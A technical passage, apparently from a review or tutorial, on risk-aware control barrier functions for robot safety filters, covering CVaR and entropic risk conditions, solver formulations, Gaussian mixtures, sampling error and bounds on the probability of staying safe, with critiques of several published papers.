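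A guarantee stated as a probability can be proved without placing any condition on unsafe states. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) require that h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x) hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and only at safe states. They prove that the machine then stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. Their proof multiplies together the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the machine has been safe so far, so what happens after the first exit doesn't affect the result. It does affect nested CVaR, which depends on how deep the violations go, including those that follow an earlier one.

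### Entropic risk

Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, so the theorem of Singletary and colleagues does not cover it. However, the proof with a constant α uses positive homogeneity only in line 3, where an inequality would be enough. Neither Ahmadi and colleagues nor Singletary and colleagues make the extension that follows.

Suppose ρ is monotone and concave, meaning that it never rates a mix of two outcomes below the weighted average of their separate ratings, and suppose ρ(0) = 0. The random value αX is a mix of X, with share α, and the constant 0, with share 1 − α. Therefore

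ρ(αX) ≥ αρ(X) + (1 − α)ρ(0) = αρ(X)

Line 3 becomes ρ₀(αh(x₁)) ≥ αρ₀(h(x₁)), which is the direction the proof needs, and the other lines don't change. Entropic risk is monotone and concave and gives 0 for the constant 0, so a filter that uses it also keeps the nested risk at or above α^t h(x₀). The inequality in line 3 can have a lot of slack. For action B from the earlier examples, the entropic risk at θ = 1 is about 0.42. Multiplying the outcomes by 0.8 gives an entropic risk of about 0.49, well above the lower bound of 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.34.

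The inequality is familiar in finance. *Star-Shaped deviations* (2022) gives the counterpart for losses, which follows from convexity when ρ(0) ≤ 0. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) studies measures that must satisfy the inequality, a property called star-shapedness, instead of positive homogeneity. VaR and the convex measures are star-shaped. The induction requires only monotonicity and star-shapedness, and all six measures in the earlier table have both.

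For entropic risk the result is also easier to interpret. Because applying the measure step by step gives the same number as applying it once, the nesting drops out and the guarantee concerns the ordinary entropic risk of h(x_t):

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θh(x_t))] ≥ α^t h(x₀)

Lederer and colleagues use a slightly different condition, published in June 2025:

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θh(x⁺))] ≥ αh(x) + ε for every state with h(x) ≥ 0

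They add a positive margin ε to the required value and leave out unsafe states, which they can do because their guarantee, like that of Mestres and colleagues, is a probability of staying safe for a given number of steps. Their barrier function h is also somewhat different. It is a threshold minus the expected total future cost of following a safe controller, with high costs for unsafe states. With a suitable threshold, every state with h ≥ 0 is safe, though some safe states may have a negative h.

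The margin ε matters most at the boundary h(x) = 0, where the term αh(x) vanishes and the entropic risk of the next value need only be ε. By an exponential bound like the one behind EVaR, the probability of a negative next value is then at most exp(−θε). If ε is zero, this bound is 1 and excludes nothing. Lederer and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand in their experiments and chose α = 0.1 and ε = 0. With these settings, their probability bound is uninformative after the first step, so the low number of violations they observed is only an empirical result. Risk-safety does not require the margin, so the induction would still guarantee it at ε = 0, but only if the condition also held at the unsafe states they leave out.

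### Reaching the safe set from outside

A machine may also start outside the safe set, for example because someone has stepped in front of it. The lower bound α^t h(x₀) is then negative and rises towards zero without reaching it. With h(x₀) = −1 and α = 0.9, it is −0.35 after ten steps. Singletary and colleagues conclude that the system becomes risk-safe in the limit, which is right only in the sense that the bound gets arbitrarily close to zero.

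To guarantee arrival after a definite number of steps, they strengthen the condition to

ρ(h(x⁺)) ≥ γh(x) + ε(1 − γ) for every state x

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that plays the role of α, and ε is positive. Subtracting ε from both sides and using translation gives

ρ(h(x⁺) − ε) ≥ γ(h(x) − ε)

This is the original barrier condition for the function h − ε, which is non-negative on a smaller set, the states with h(x) ≥ ε. The earlier theorem therefore applies to h − ε, and adding ε back shows that the nested risk of h(x_t) is at least

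ε + γ^t (h(x₀) − ε)

The controller aims at the smaller set. It may never reach that set, but on its way there the nested risk of h passes zero. Singletary and colleagues call the original set reachable when this happens, and solving for t gives their bound on the number of steps:

t ≤ log((ε − h(x₀))/ε) / log(1/γ), rounded up to a whole number

With h(x₀) = −1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the fraction inside the first logarithm is 1.1/0.1 = 11, and log 11 / log(1/0.9) is about 22.8, so the bound is 23 steps. The lower bound on the nested risk is −0.0083 after 22 steps and 0.0025 after 23. The condition requires only a small increase at each step. From h = −1, for example, the risk of the next value must be at least −0.89.

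A larger ε lowers the bound on the number of steps. With the same start and γ, the bound is 11 steps for ε = 0.5 and 7 steps for ε = 1. But ε cannot exceed the maximum value of h, because the condition would then require an even larger value at the step after the point where h is largest. Singletary and colleagues fix γ, search for the largest ε at which the condition still holds, and report the corresponding number of steps.

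In their simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, h(x₀) = −0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, so the formula gives 0.3667. They read this as 0.3667 seconds and report that h became positive after 0.08 seconds, "well below the theoretical guarantee". But the formula counts steps, so the bound rounds up to one step. The cart starts outside the set and needs at least one step to enter it, so a simulation can at best match this bound.

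A machine can reach the set in this sense and still be outside it on some runs. On the staircase, the CVaR of the next barrier value was 1.4 even though a tenth of the outcomes were unsafe. Singletary and colleagues overlook this difference when they extend the bound to several sets. They conclude that the state itself lies in all of them by the final step, but the bound implies only that the nested risk is non-negative.

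Lederer and colleagues use a margin of the same form as the one here. Setting the margin to 0.01 and α to 0.9 gives the finite-time condition with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The step from h to h − ε uses only the translation property, which entropic risk has, so the 23-step bound also holds for entropic risk if the controller meets the condition outside the safe set too.

### Several safe sets

A robot usually has more than one thing to avoid. Suppose each requirement i has its own barrier function h_i. The smallest of the h_i is non-negative exactly where all of them are, so it is a barrier function for the states that meet every requirement. The condition becomes

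ρ(min h_i(x⁺)) ≥ α min h_i(x)

and the theorem keeps the nested risk of the minimum at or above zero. Every h_i is at least as large as the minimum, so by monotonicity each one has a non-negative nested risk too. Ahmadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by picking out the smallest barrier function and treating it as the same one for every outcome. In fact different slips can make different functions the smallest, but the conclusion needs only that no h_i is below the minimum.

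If the engineer only wants each h_i to be risk-safe on its own, they can impose a separate condition ρ(h_i(x⁺)) ≥ αh_i(x) for each i, instead of using the minimum, and apply the theorem to each. Using the minimum is stricter because bad outcomes for every h_i count toward the same tail. For example, a robot in the middle of a corridor might have a barrier value of 0.5 metres for each wall and sideways slips that are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. At β = 0.1, the CVaR of the next value is about 0.32 for either wall but only 0.29 for the minimum, since large slips to the left and to the right both count as bad outcomes. With α = 0.6, the required value is 0.30, so the robot meets both separate conditions but not the joint one. Stepping sideways does not help because the robot is already in the middle.

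Sometimes meeting any one of the requirements is enough. To stay out of a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be beyond its left side, its right side, its front or its back, and it does not matter which. The largest of the h_i is non-negative exactly where at least one of them is, so the engineer uses

ρ(max h_i(x⁺)) ≥ α max h_i(x)

This secures only the union of the sets. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether h₁ is 1 or −1, and let h₂ = −h₁. One of the two is always 1, so the maximum is always 1 and the condition holds for every α below 1. Yet at β = 0.5, h₁ and h₂ each have a CVaR of −1, so neither set is safe by itself, although the machine is always in one of them. Ahmadi and colleagues end their proof for the maximum by saying that the inequality holds for at least one i, but an inequality for the maximum does not establish it for any particular i. This makes no difference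 for the rectangular obstacle, but it would matter if the sets were two landing sites and the aircraft had to commit to one.

The finite-time condition applies to combined barrier functions in the same way, with their minimum or maximum in place of h. For example, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, if two barrier functions start at −1 and −0.3, their minimum starts at −1 and the bound for entering both sets is again 23 steps. Their maximum starts at −0.3, so the bound for entering at least one of the sets is 14 steps.

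Ahmadi and colleagues also allow a requirement to be reversed, so that the machine must stay where h is zero or negative. The barrier function is then −h. The lower tail of −h corresponds to the upper tail of h, so the filter must compute the CVaR of −h separately instead of negating the CVaR of h. For the coin, h₁ and −h₁ both have a CVaR of −1.

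## Turning the condition into a constraint a solver can handle

Whenever the filter runs, its solver compares many actions and needs to know which of them satisfy CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x). Averaging the worst β fraction of outcomes is an awkward way to find out. Which outcomes are the worst depends on the action, so the solver would have to sort them again for every candidate. The formula for CVaR in the earlier table of risk measures avoids the sorting. With ζ as the auxiliary variable, since t now stands for time, the formula is

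CVaR_β(X) = highest value over ζ of ζ − E[max(ζ − X, 0)]/β

### From a tail average to linear inequalities

If ζ rises slightly, the first term of the expression to be maximised, g(ζ), rises by the same amount, and the subtracted term rises by P(X < ζ)/β times that amount, because only outcomes below ζ contribute to it. The slope of g is therefore 1 − P(X < ζ)/β. It is positive while P(X < ζ) is less than β and negative once it is greater, so g peaks at the VaR. The term E[max(VaR − X, 0)]/β is the average amount by which outcomes in the tail fall short of the VaR. Subtracting it from the VaR gives the average of the tail, which is the CVaR. The argument also works when only part of an outcome's probability belongs to the tail, because that outcome equals the VaR and has no shortfall.

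Action B from the earlier examples leads to 1.2 with probability 0.95 and to −2 otherwise. With β = 0.1, g(ζ) = ζ − 0.05(ζ + 2)/0.1 = 0.5ζ − 1 for ζ between −2 and 1.2. It rises to −0.4 at ζ = 1.2 and then falls, so the CVaR is −0.4, as before.

Because the CVaR is the maximum of g over ζ, it is at least αh(x) exactly when some ζ satisfies g(ζ) ≥ αh(x). The solver can therefore treat ζ as another unknown and choose it together with the action. It does not have to maximize g, because g never exceeds the CVaR and any ζ that satisfies the inequality is enough to show that the action meets the CVaR condition.

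Suppose the engineer has N samples of the noise with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and let h_i(u) be the next barrier value under sample i. A new variable s_i for each sample takes the place of max(ζ − h_i(u), 0), and the constraint becomes

s_i ≥ ζ − h_i(u) and s_i ≥ 0 for every i

ζ − (p₁s₁ + … + p_N s_N)/β ≥ αh(x)

The solver can make s_i larger than the actual shortfall, but this only makes the last inequality harder to meet. If every h_i is affine in u, meaning a constant plus a linear term, all 2N + 1 inequalities are linear. The filter's objective is quadratic, so the problem is then a quadratic program. With 50 samples and a two-dimensional action, the program is small by current standards, with 53 unknowns and 101 inequalities, plus any limits on the action.

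Even this is often unnecessary. If h is affine and the noise is added to the next state, the noise shifts h(x⁺) by an amount that does not depend on the action. By the translation property, the CVaR of h(x⁺) is then the noise-free value of h plus the CVaR of the shift. The engineer can compute the CVaR of the shift in advance, from as many samples as they like, and the filter needs only one linear inequality.

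### A sign error in the first CVaR filter

Ahmadi and colleagues assumed a linear model whose coefficients depend on the noise, a finite list of disturbances and a linear barrier function. These assumptions lead to the quadratic program above, but they arrived at a harder problem because of the upper-tail formula mentioned earlier:

lowest value over ζ of ζ + E[max(X − ζ, 0)]/β

The upper-tail average is convex in u, and the actions at which a convex function is large enough do not generally form a convex set. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore used difference-of-convex programming, in which a solver repeatedly replaces the part that makes a constraint nonconvex with a linear approximation and may stop at a local solution. They report that this typically took 100 to 700 steps and less than 10 seconds on a laptop. The lower-tail CVaR is concave in u under the same assumptions, so constraining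 it to be large enough does not require difference-of-convex programming.

The printed program also lets the solver choose ζ, which is a worse problem than the wrong tail. The minimum of the expression over ζ is at least αh(x) only if the expression meets that bound for every ζ. Letting the solver choose would be valid for a maximum, where one ζ is enough. Here, the solver can set ζ above all the possible barrier values, so that the expectation is zero and the expression equals ζ, which can be as large as necessary. Every action within the hardware limits then satisfies the constraint, so the program's true solution is the nominal action, unchanged.

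Their simulated robot instead stayed clear of an obstacle at β = 0.1 and went slightly too far at β = 0.999, as one would expect from a lower-tail filter, so the code presumably differed from the printed program. The formula appears in the first version of the preprint by Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, *Risk-Sensitive Path Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (November 2020), and again in the March 2021 version. The abstract of the journal article, *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions*, still mentions difference convex programs, so the error probably reached the published version.

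Singletary and colleagues corrected the signs in 2022. In *A Risk-Aware Control*, Kishida still distinguishes her condition from theirs, arguing that the CVaR of h and the CVaR of −h belong to opposite tails. That objection applies to the 2020 preprint, but with the corrected formula the two conditions are the same for any single noise distribution.

### CVaR and chance constraints with three scenarios

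A chance constraint can be much harder to solve than a CVaR constraint. Suppose a boat on the edge of its safe set has to choose a thrust u, so that the required value αh(x) is zero. The next barrier value depends on the current in the water:

| Scenario | Probability | Next barrier value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2u − 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5u − 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |

More thrust helps in scenario 1 and hurts in scenario 2. With β = 0.3, the chance constraint allows either scenario to be unsafe, but not both. Scenario 1 is safe when u ≥ 0.5 and scenario 2 when u ≤ −0.5, so an action is acceptable if u ≤ −0.5 or u ≥ 0.5, but not if it falls between those values.

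CVaR averages the outcomes in the worst 0.3 of the probability. It is always negative when u is below 0.3. When u is above 0.3, scenario 2 is the worst and makes up 0.2 of the tail. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second-worst scenario, which is scenario 1 up to u = 2 and scenario 3 beyond that. The CVaR is then (u − 1.5)/3 up to u = 2 and (2.5 − u)/3 afterwards, so it is non-negative only for 1.5 ≤ u ≤ 2.5.

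| u | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Chance constraint | CVaR at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | 0 | passes | −1.33 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | fails | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | passes | −0.33 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | passes | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.25 | passes | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | passes | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | −2.25 | passes | −0.50 |

Because of the gap, if the nominal controller's output u changes from −0.01 to 0.01, the chance-constrained filter's output jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, which reverses the thrust. The CVaR filter returns 1.5 in both cases. Its acceptable actions form a convex set, so its output never changes by more than the nominal controller's does.

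With more samples, the chance constraint makes the problem combinatorial, because the solver has to choose which samples may fail. If 5 out of 100 may fail, there are about 75 million ways to choose them. Good solvers do not try them all, but the problem is still far harder than a quadratic program of the same size.

The action u = 0.5 fails the CVaR condition with a worst outcome of −0.5, while u = 2 satisfies it with a worst outcome of −1.25 at the same probability. Convexity therefore does not make the accepted action the better one here. The tail has more probability than scenario 2 alone, so a good outcome in scenario 1 can offset a deeper violation in scenario 2. At β = 0.2 the tail contains only the worst scenario, and no action satisfies the condition.

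CVaR's computational advantage in the example also depends on the current changing the effect of the thrust. If the noise only shifts h(x⁺), as in the additive case above, the chance constraint is a single linear inequality too, with the VaR of the shift in place of its CVaR.

### Obstacles and other curved barriers

CVaR gives a convex constraint when h(x⁺) is concave in the action, but the most common barrier function for obstacles does not have this property. If d is the position of the robot relative to an obstacle and R is the distance it must keep, engineers often use the squared distance

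h = ‖d‖² − R²

which is convex in d. For a round obstacle with R = 1, the next position may be 1.2 metres to the left of the centre or 1.2 metres to the right, but not halfway between, at the centre itself. No risk measure can make this set of positions convex, since it has a hole even without noise.

A tangent solves the problem at a small cost. If the next step changes the relative position by v, the new squared distance is ‖d‖² + 2d·v + ‖v‖². The last term is never negative, and dropping it gives

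h(x⁺) ≥ h(x) + 2d·v

The right side is affine in v. Because CVaR is monotone, if the CVaR of the right side meets the requirement, so does the CVaR of the true barrier value. For a robot 3 metres from the centre of an obstacle with R = 1, h is 8, and α = 0.8 requires a next value of at least 6.4. Without noise, the exact condition allows the robot to approach by 0.28 metres, and the tangent condition allows 0.27. The exact condition also allows a 6-metre step straight through the obstacle, because it checks only the end point, where h is again 8. The tangent condition excludes this step.

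In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the filter works in continuous time and limits how fast h may fall. It requires H ≥ 0, where

H = dh/dt + α₀h

and α₀ is a positive constant. The rate of change of the squared distance is 2d times the relative velocity. It is therefore affine both in the robot's velocity and in the uncertain velocity of the obstacle, so the curvature disappears. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, this is the tangent constraint again, with α₀ equal to 1 − α divided by the length of a time step.

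If the robot controls its acceleration instead, the action does not appear in dh/dt unless h includes the speed. Singletary and colleagues included it for a cart that must not pass the position p = 0. Their barrier function is −2a_max p − v² sgn(v), where v is the speed and a_max the largest acceleration, and it is positive when the cart has room to brake. It is concave in v while the cart moves towards the limit but convex while it moves away. They used a general nonlinear solver, which took about 0.7 milliseconds per action on a laptop.

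The guarantee holds for any action that satisfies the constraint, so a local solver does not have to find the one closest to the nominal action. However, the solver may fail to find a feasible action even when one exists, which leaves the filter with no action to output.

### Normal noise

With an affine barrier function and normal noise, the filter needs no samples. If h(x⁺) has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

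CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) = μ − σφ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(β) is its β-quantile. The formula follows from the fact that a standard normal variable has an average of −φ(z)/Φ(z) over the values below z. Here Φ(z) is the probability of those values, which equals β at the quantile.

The table below lists the multiples of σ that each measure subtracts from the mean. The last column gives the worst case over all distributions with the same mean and variance.

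| Tail level β | Chance constraint | CVaR | Probability of violation under CVaR | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.212 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.842 | 1.400 | 0.081 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.282 | 1.755 | 0.040 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.063 | 0.0196 | 4.359 |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 2.665 | 0.0038 | 9.950 |

The fourth column gives the probability that h(x⁺) falls short of the required value when an action only just satisfies the CVaR condition. At β = 0.05 this probability is 0.0196, so the CVaR filter accepts the same actions as a chance constraint at level 0.0196. The equivalent level is about 0.4β throughout the table. For a single normal distribution, then, a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a chance constraint at a smaller level. Wang and colleagues prove the conversion in general form and use it to tighten their safety bound.

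If the noise is additive, σ does not depend on the action and the constraint is linear. If the noise also changes the effect of the action, σ depends on u and the constraint becomes a second-order cone constraint, which is still convex and can be handled efficiently by standard solvers. The same is true of the chance constraint for any β up to 0.5, so the gap in the boat's acceptable actions could not occur with normal noise at β = 0.3.

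### When only the mean and covariance are known

Kishida's worst-case CVaR guards against every distribution with a given mean and covariance. For an affine h, its multiplier has a simple form:

√((1 − β)/β)

The reason comes from the dual view of CVaR, in which the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that averages 1 and never exceeds 1/β. The average of the squared factor is then at most 1/β, so the factor's variance is at most 1/β − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reweighting cannot move the mean by more than σ√(1/β − 1), which is the expression above. A two-valued distribution, like the earlier one with a tenth of its probability three standard deviations below the mean, reaches this limit.

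Instead of using the closed form, Kishida computes the margin with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. This method also works for functions that are quadratic in the noise. If h is affine, the margin does not depend on the state or the action, so the semidefinite program has to run only once, and the filter is a quadratic program with a single linear constraint.

For a polytope, a region with several flat sides, there is one such constraint per side. These constraints can conflict, so Kishida suggests a version of the filter that allows violations but penalizes them in the objective. This version always returns an action but no longer guarantees that the condition holds. An ellipsoid needs more approximation because its barrier function is quadratic, which makes the noise and the action multiply each other. Kishida bounds this product to obtain a condition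 that is sufficient but not necessary. In her simulation of an inverted pendulum, the filter for the ellipsoid was not always feasible, so she used the version with the penalty.

For general concave barrier functions with limited curvature, she derives a condition that a semidefinite program can check for a given action. The solver can't optimise over the action directly, because the condition depends on it in too complicated a way. Her *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2023) combines the worst-case margin with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and supplies the mean and covariance.

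The pendulum simulation also shows how the retention factor α enlarges a margin. Without disturbances, the filtered trajectories must stay farther from the boundary than the worst-case CVaR of the noise, which is the distance *A Risk-Aware Control* states. If m is the deduction for risk, the filter requires h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x) + m when no disturbance occurs, and a trajectory that follows this limit settles at h = m/(1 − α) rather than at m. With Kishida's settings for the half-space, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, m is about 0.005 and h cannot fall below about 0.024, five times as much.

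### Mixtures of normal distributions

Wang and colleagues model the motion of obstacles with Gaussian mixtures. A pedestrian at a kerb, for example, may wait or step into the road, and a single normal distribution centred between the two describes neither. In a mixture, each mode m, such as waiting or crossing, has probability w_m and its own normal distribution of velocity. H is then a mixture of normal distributions too.

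The CVaR of a mixture has no simple closed form, because one first has to search numerically for its VaR. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues require every mode to pass separately:

CVaR of H in mode m, at level β_m, ≥ 0 for every m

With the formula for normal noise, each of these constraints is a linear inequality in the action, so the filter is again a quadratic program. The paper calls the set of constraints a "tractable sufficient surrogate" for the CVaR constraint on the mixture.

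Requiring each mode to pass separately is tractable, but it doesn't guarantee that the mixture passes. Suppose two modes have equal weights and β = 0.5 for both. In the first, H is always 0, so its CVaR is 0 and it passes. In the second, H is normal with mean 0.798σ. According to the table, the deduction at β = 0.5 is also 0.798σ, so this mode's CVaR is 0 and it passes too. The worst half of the mixture consists of all the negative outcomes from the second mode, plus zeros from the first. Its average is about −0.12σ, so the mixture fails.

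The mode-by-mode test fixes in advance how much of the tail comes from each mode, here half of each. The real tail takes the worst outcomes wherever they are. In the example, it takes only 21 per cent of the second mode's outcomes, which are all negative, and 79 per cent of the first mode's. In general, the CVaR of a mixture is

lowest value of Σ w_m b_m CVaR_{b_m}(H_m)/β over all b_m between 0 and 1 with Σ w_m b_m = β

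where H_m is H in mode m. Wang and colleagues check one choice of the b_m, while the formula runs over all of them. Nor does the example depend on the first mode having no spread, since a very small spread changes the result very little. At the more usual level β = 0.05, the same construction gives a CVaR of about −0.07σ, so the error need not be large.

The chance constraint still holds. If a mode passes at level β_m, its probability of a negative H is at most β_m, and the mixture's probability is the weighted average of the modes' probabilities. In the example it is about 0.11, well below the permitted 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove a probabilistic safety guarantee that relies on this result, not on the claim about the mixture's CVaR. Their filter is best understood as a cautious chance constraint that uses CVaR formulas within each mode.

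When a mode is rare, Wang and colleagues' condition can also be much stricter than a condition on the CVaR of the mixture. Suppose H is 10 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. At β = 0.05 the CVaR of the mixture is 7.8, but the CVaR of the rare mode is −1, so the filter rejects the action. Wang and colleagues allow different levels for different modes as long as their weighted average is β, but their implementation uses the same level for all modes.

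The exact constraint is less difficult than the search for the VaR suggests. With ζ as an additional unknown, the constraint on the mixture becomes

ζ − Σ w_m E[max(ζ − H_m, 0)]/β ≥ 0

Each expectation has a closed form for a normal distribution and is convex in ζ and u, so the solver can find the action and ζ together. It solves a smooth convex problem with one extra variable instead of a quadratic program. This difference matters to Wang and colleagues because they train a controller through the filter.

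### Few samples in the tail

Sample-based filters estimate the CVaR from the few samples that fall in the tail, which is five out of 100 when β = 0.05. If the noise is normal, the standard error of the estimate at this β is about 2.5σ/√N, or 0.25σ for 100 samples. The margin deducted is 2.06σ, so an error of 12 per cent is typical, and heavier tails make the error larger.

The errors also tend to be on the dangerous side. The solver chooses the ζ that maximizes the sample version of g, and the average of such a maximum is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. The estimated CVaR is therefore too high on average, which makes the filter less cautious than β suggests. For example, with ten samples of normal noise and β = 0.05, the estimate is the worst sample, which lies on average 1.54σ below the mean, while the correct value is 2.06σ below it. Lowering β does not help, because the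 estimate equals the worst sample whenever β is at or below 1/N.

The source of the samples matters as much as their number. Ahmadi and colleagues ran several hours of walking simulations to find a region that contained their model's errors, then drew random points from that region and gave them equal probabilities. Setting β = 0.1 therefore covers the worst tenth of the drawn points, not the worst tenth of the errors that occur when the robot walks.

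If the noise is additive and h is affine, extra samples don't slow the filter, because the engineer can compute the CVaR of the shift in advance. With 100,000 samples, the standard error is below 0.01σ. In other cases, each extra sample adds a variable and two inequalities to the problem that the filter must solve at each step. Wang and colleagues give this added computation as a reason to prefer closed formulas.

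An engineer can also replace the exact CVaR with a guarantee that accounts for the chance of unrepresentative samples. Mestres and colleagues derive two conditions that give such a guarantee for the chance constraint, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one from the scenario approach, which requires the action to be safe for a number of sampled disturbances. Both conditions limit the probability that the action fails under the next disturbance, and this limit holds with a stated confidence over the draw of samples. For example, if an action chosen before sampling is safe for all 90 independent samples, one can be 99 per cent confident that its probability of failure is at most 5 per cent. The filter needs more samples if it also uses them to choose the action.

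### Whether CVaR filters are too conservative

Mestres and colleagues, who published their probabilistic barrier functions in October 2025, don't use CVaR because, they say, controllers based on it can be "quite conservative in practice" and are tractable only for a small class of dynamics and safety constraints. They make both points in their review of earlier work, without an experiment or calculation to support them.

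CVaR is more conservative than a chance constraint at equal β. With normal noise and β = 0.05, its deduction is 25 per cent larger than that of an exact chance constraint, and the retention factor α amplifies this difference. For the robot on the slippery floor, with α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and slips of 0.1 metres, the filter stops allowing forward steps when h falls to 0.64 metres under the chance constraint and 0.88 metres under CVaR. The engineer can make the two deductions equal by raising β to about 0.25 for CVaR. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 has a larger effect, reducing the CVaR filter's limit to 0.35 metres.

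The conditions that Mestres and colleagues propose are more conservative than CVaR with normal noise. One of them uses only the mean and variance and subtracts √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This is also the multiplier for worst-case CVaR, and it equals 4.359 at δ = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the slippery-floor robot would have to stop at h = 1.5 metres. The comparison is not quite fair, because this condition holds for any distribution with the given variance, while the CVaR figure assumes a normal one. For an affine h, the condition is no different from Kishida's worst-case CVaR, which uses the same information.

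Another of their conditions needs only the mean of the difference h(x⁺) − αh(x) and an upper bound b on the difference that holds for all safe states and actions. The mean must be at least (1 − δ)b. With δ = 0.05, the controller must find an action at every safe state, including those on the boundary, that brings the mean to within 5 per cent of b, which few robots could do.

Their objection about tractability is accurate, but it also applies to their own conditions, which they note are generally not convex in the action, for the same reason as in filters without noise. Their condition for concave barrier functions is convex when the dynamics are affine in the action and the noise is additive, but so is the CVaR constraint. For convex barrier functions, such as the squared distance to an obstacle, they recommend heuristics for non-convex quadratic problems. The tangent would work equally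 well for their conditions, because if a lower bound on h(x⁺) satisfies a chance constraint, h(x⁺) satisfies it too.

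## Converting the risk level into a probability of staying safe

Whoever approves a robot for use will probably want to know how likely it is to stay in the safe set for a whole run. A non-negative nested risk does not give this probability directly, but the tail level β can be used to derive a lower bound on it. The bound is simple for one step, but over a hundred steps it is much weaker than one might expect from a small β.

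### A single step

If CVaR_β(X) ≥ 0, the probability that X is negative is less than β. If it were β or more, the worst β fraction of outcomes would all be negative, and so would their average, CVaR_β(X).

The filter requires CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x), so the same argument applies to h(x⁺) − αh(x). With probability above 1 − β, the next barrier value satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and a machine that is safe now is still safe one step later.

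The converse fails. Action B from the earlier examples has a violation probability of 0.05, which is below β = 0.1, but its CVaR at level β is −0.4.

No bound smaller than β holds for every distribution. Suppose β = 0.05 and X is −0.01 with probability 0.049 and 1 otherwise. Good outcomes make up only a fiftieth of the tail, but the CVaR is still positive. The bound is smaller when violations are large, because offsetting them takes more good outcomes in the tail. If h never exceeds h_max and every violation is at least d below zero, the violation probability is at most βh_max/(h_max + d). For B's two outcomes, 1.2 and −2, with β = 0.1, this bound is 3.75 per cent.

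### A whole run

Mestres and colleagues proved a bound for chance constraints, and the one-step result extends it to CVaR. The probability of staying safe for K steps is the product of the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the machine has been safe so far. Each factor is at least 1 − β, so the product is at least (1 − β)^K.

| Tail level β | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
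|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.0005 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

A level of 0.05, which sounds cautious, guarantees only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps. Let δ now be the permitted probability of leaving the safe set at any time during the run. The engineer then needs

β ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K)

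which is roughly δ/K. For a 95 per cent guarantee over 100 steps, β must be about 0.0005.

How much the deduction from the mean grows as β shrinks depends on what the engineer knows about the noise. With normal noise, it rises from 2.06 standard deviations at β = 0.05 to 3.55 at β = 0.0005. An engineer who trusts the normal model can use a β of about 0.0013 and deduct 3.28 standard deviations, because the violation probability is then well below β. On the slippery floor, that is 33 centimetres, compared with 21 at β = 0.05. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, the deduction at β = 0.0005 is 44.7 standard deviations, or about 4.5 metres on the same floor. Sampling does not avoid the problem, because with fewer than 2,000 samples the estimated CVaR at β = 0.0005 is just the worst sample.

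The retention factor α does not appear in the bound, which holds even for α = 0. An engineer who cares only about this guarantee could therefore lower α to recover some of the lost space. However, a robot that gives up its margin quickly is more likely to reach a state where the filter is infeasible.

CVaR is never above the mean, so a CVaR filter also satisfies the mean-based condition, and the mean-based bound applies to it. In the earlier example with α = 0.99, that bound guarantees a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 100 steps, compared with 0.6 per cent from β = 0.05. Over long runs, the mean-based bound is better whenever α is greater than 1 − β.

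Near the boundary, (1 − β)^K cannot be improved without further assumptions. A machine that starts there can fail at each step by a tiny amount with probability just under β, and otherwise move to a much larger barrier value that offsets the failures in the tail. Real robots rarely behave like this. Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor for 20 steps with a permitted failure probability of 0.1 per step, which guarantees only a 12 per cent chance of staying safe. Far fewer of their 400 runs left the corridor than the 88 per cent the bound allows. They attribute the gap to limited knowledge of the noise, a loose inequality in some of their conditions, and a proof that treats each step separately.

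No fixed β gives a useful guarantee for unlimited time. Mestres and colleagues point out that if the noise is unbounded, the machine eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, at least when the set is bounded. It can still be risk-safe forever, because a risk-safe machine may leave the set and come back.

### What risk-safety implies at one moment

If a system is risk-safe with CVaR at level β, the probability that h(x_t) is negative is at most 1 − (1 − β)^t. The proof is by induction on t. The case t = 1 is the one-step result. For larger t, let Y be the nested risk of h(x_t) starting from the random next state x₁. Risk-safety means that CVaR_β(Y) ≥ 0, so Y is non-negative with probability at least 1 − β. From any x₁ where Y is non-negative, the bound for t − 1 steps implies that h(x_t) is non-negative with probability at least (1 − β)^(t−1). Multiplying these two bounds shows that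 h(x_t) is non-negative with probability at least (1 − β)^t.

The theorem of Singletary and colleagues gives a slightly stronger result when the barrier condition holds everywhere. The nested risk is then at least α^t h(x₀), so by the translation property the same bound applies to the probability that h(x_t) falls below α^t h(x₀), not only below zero.

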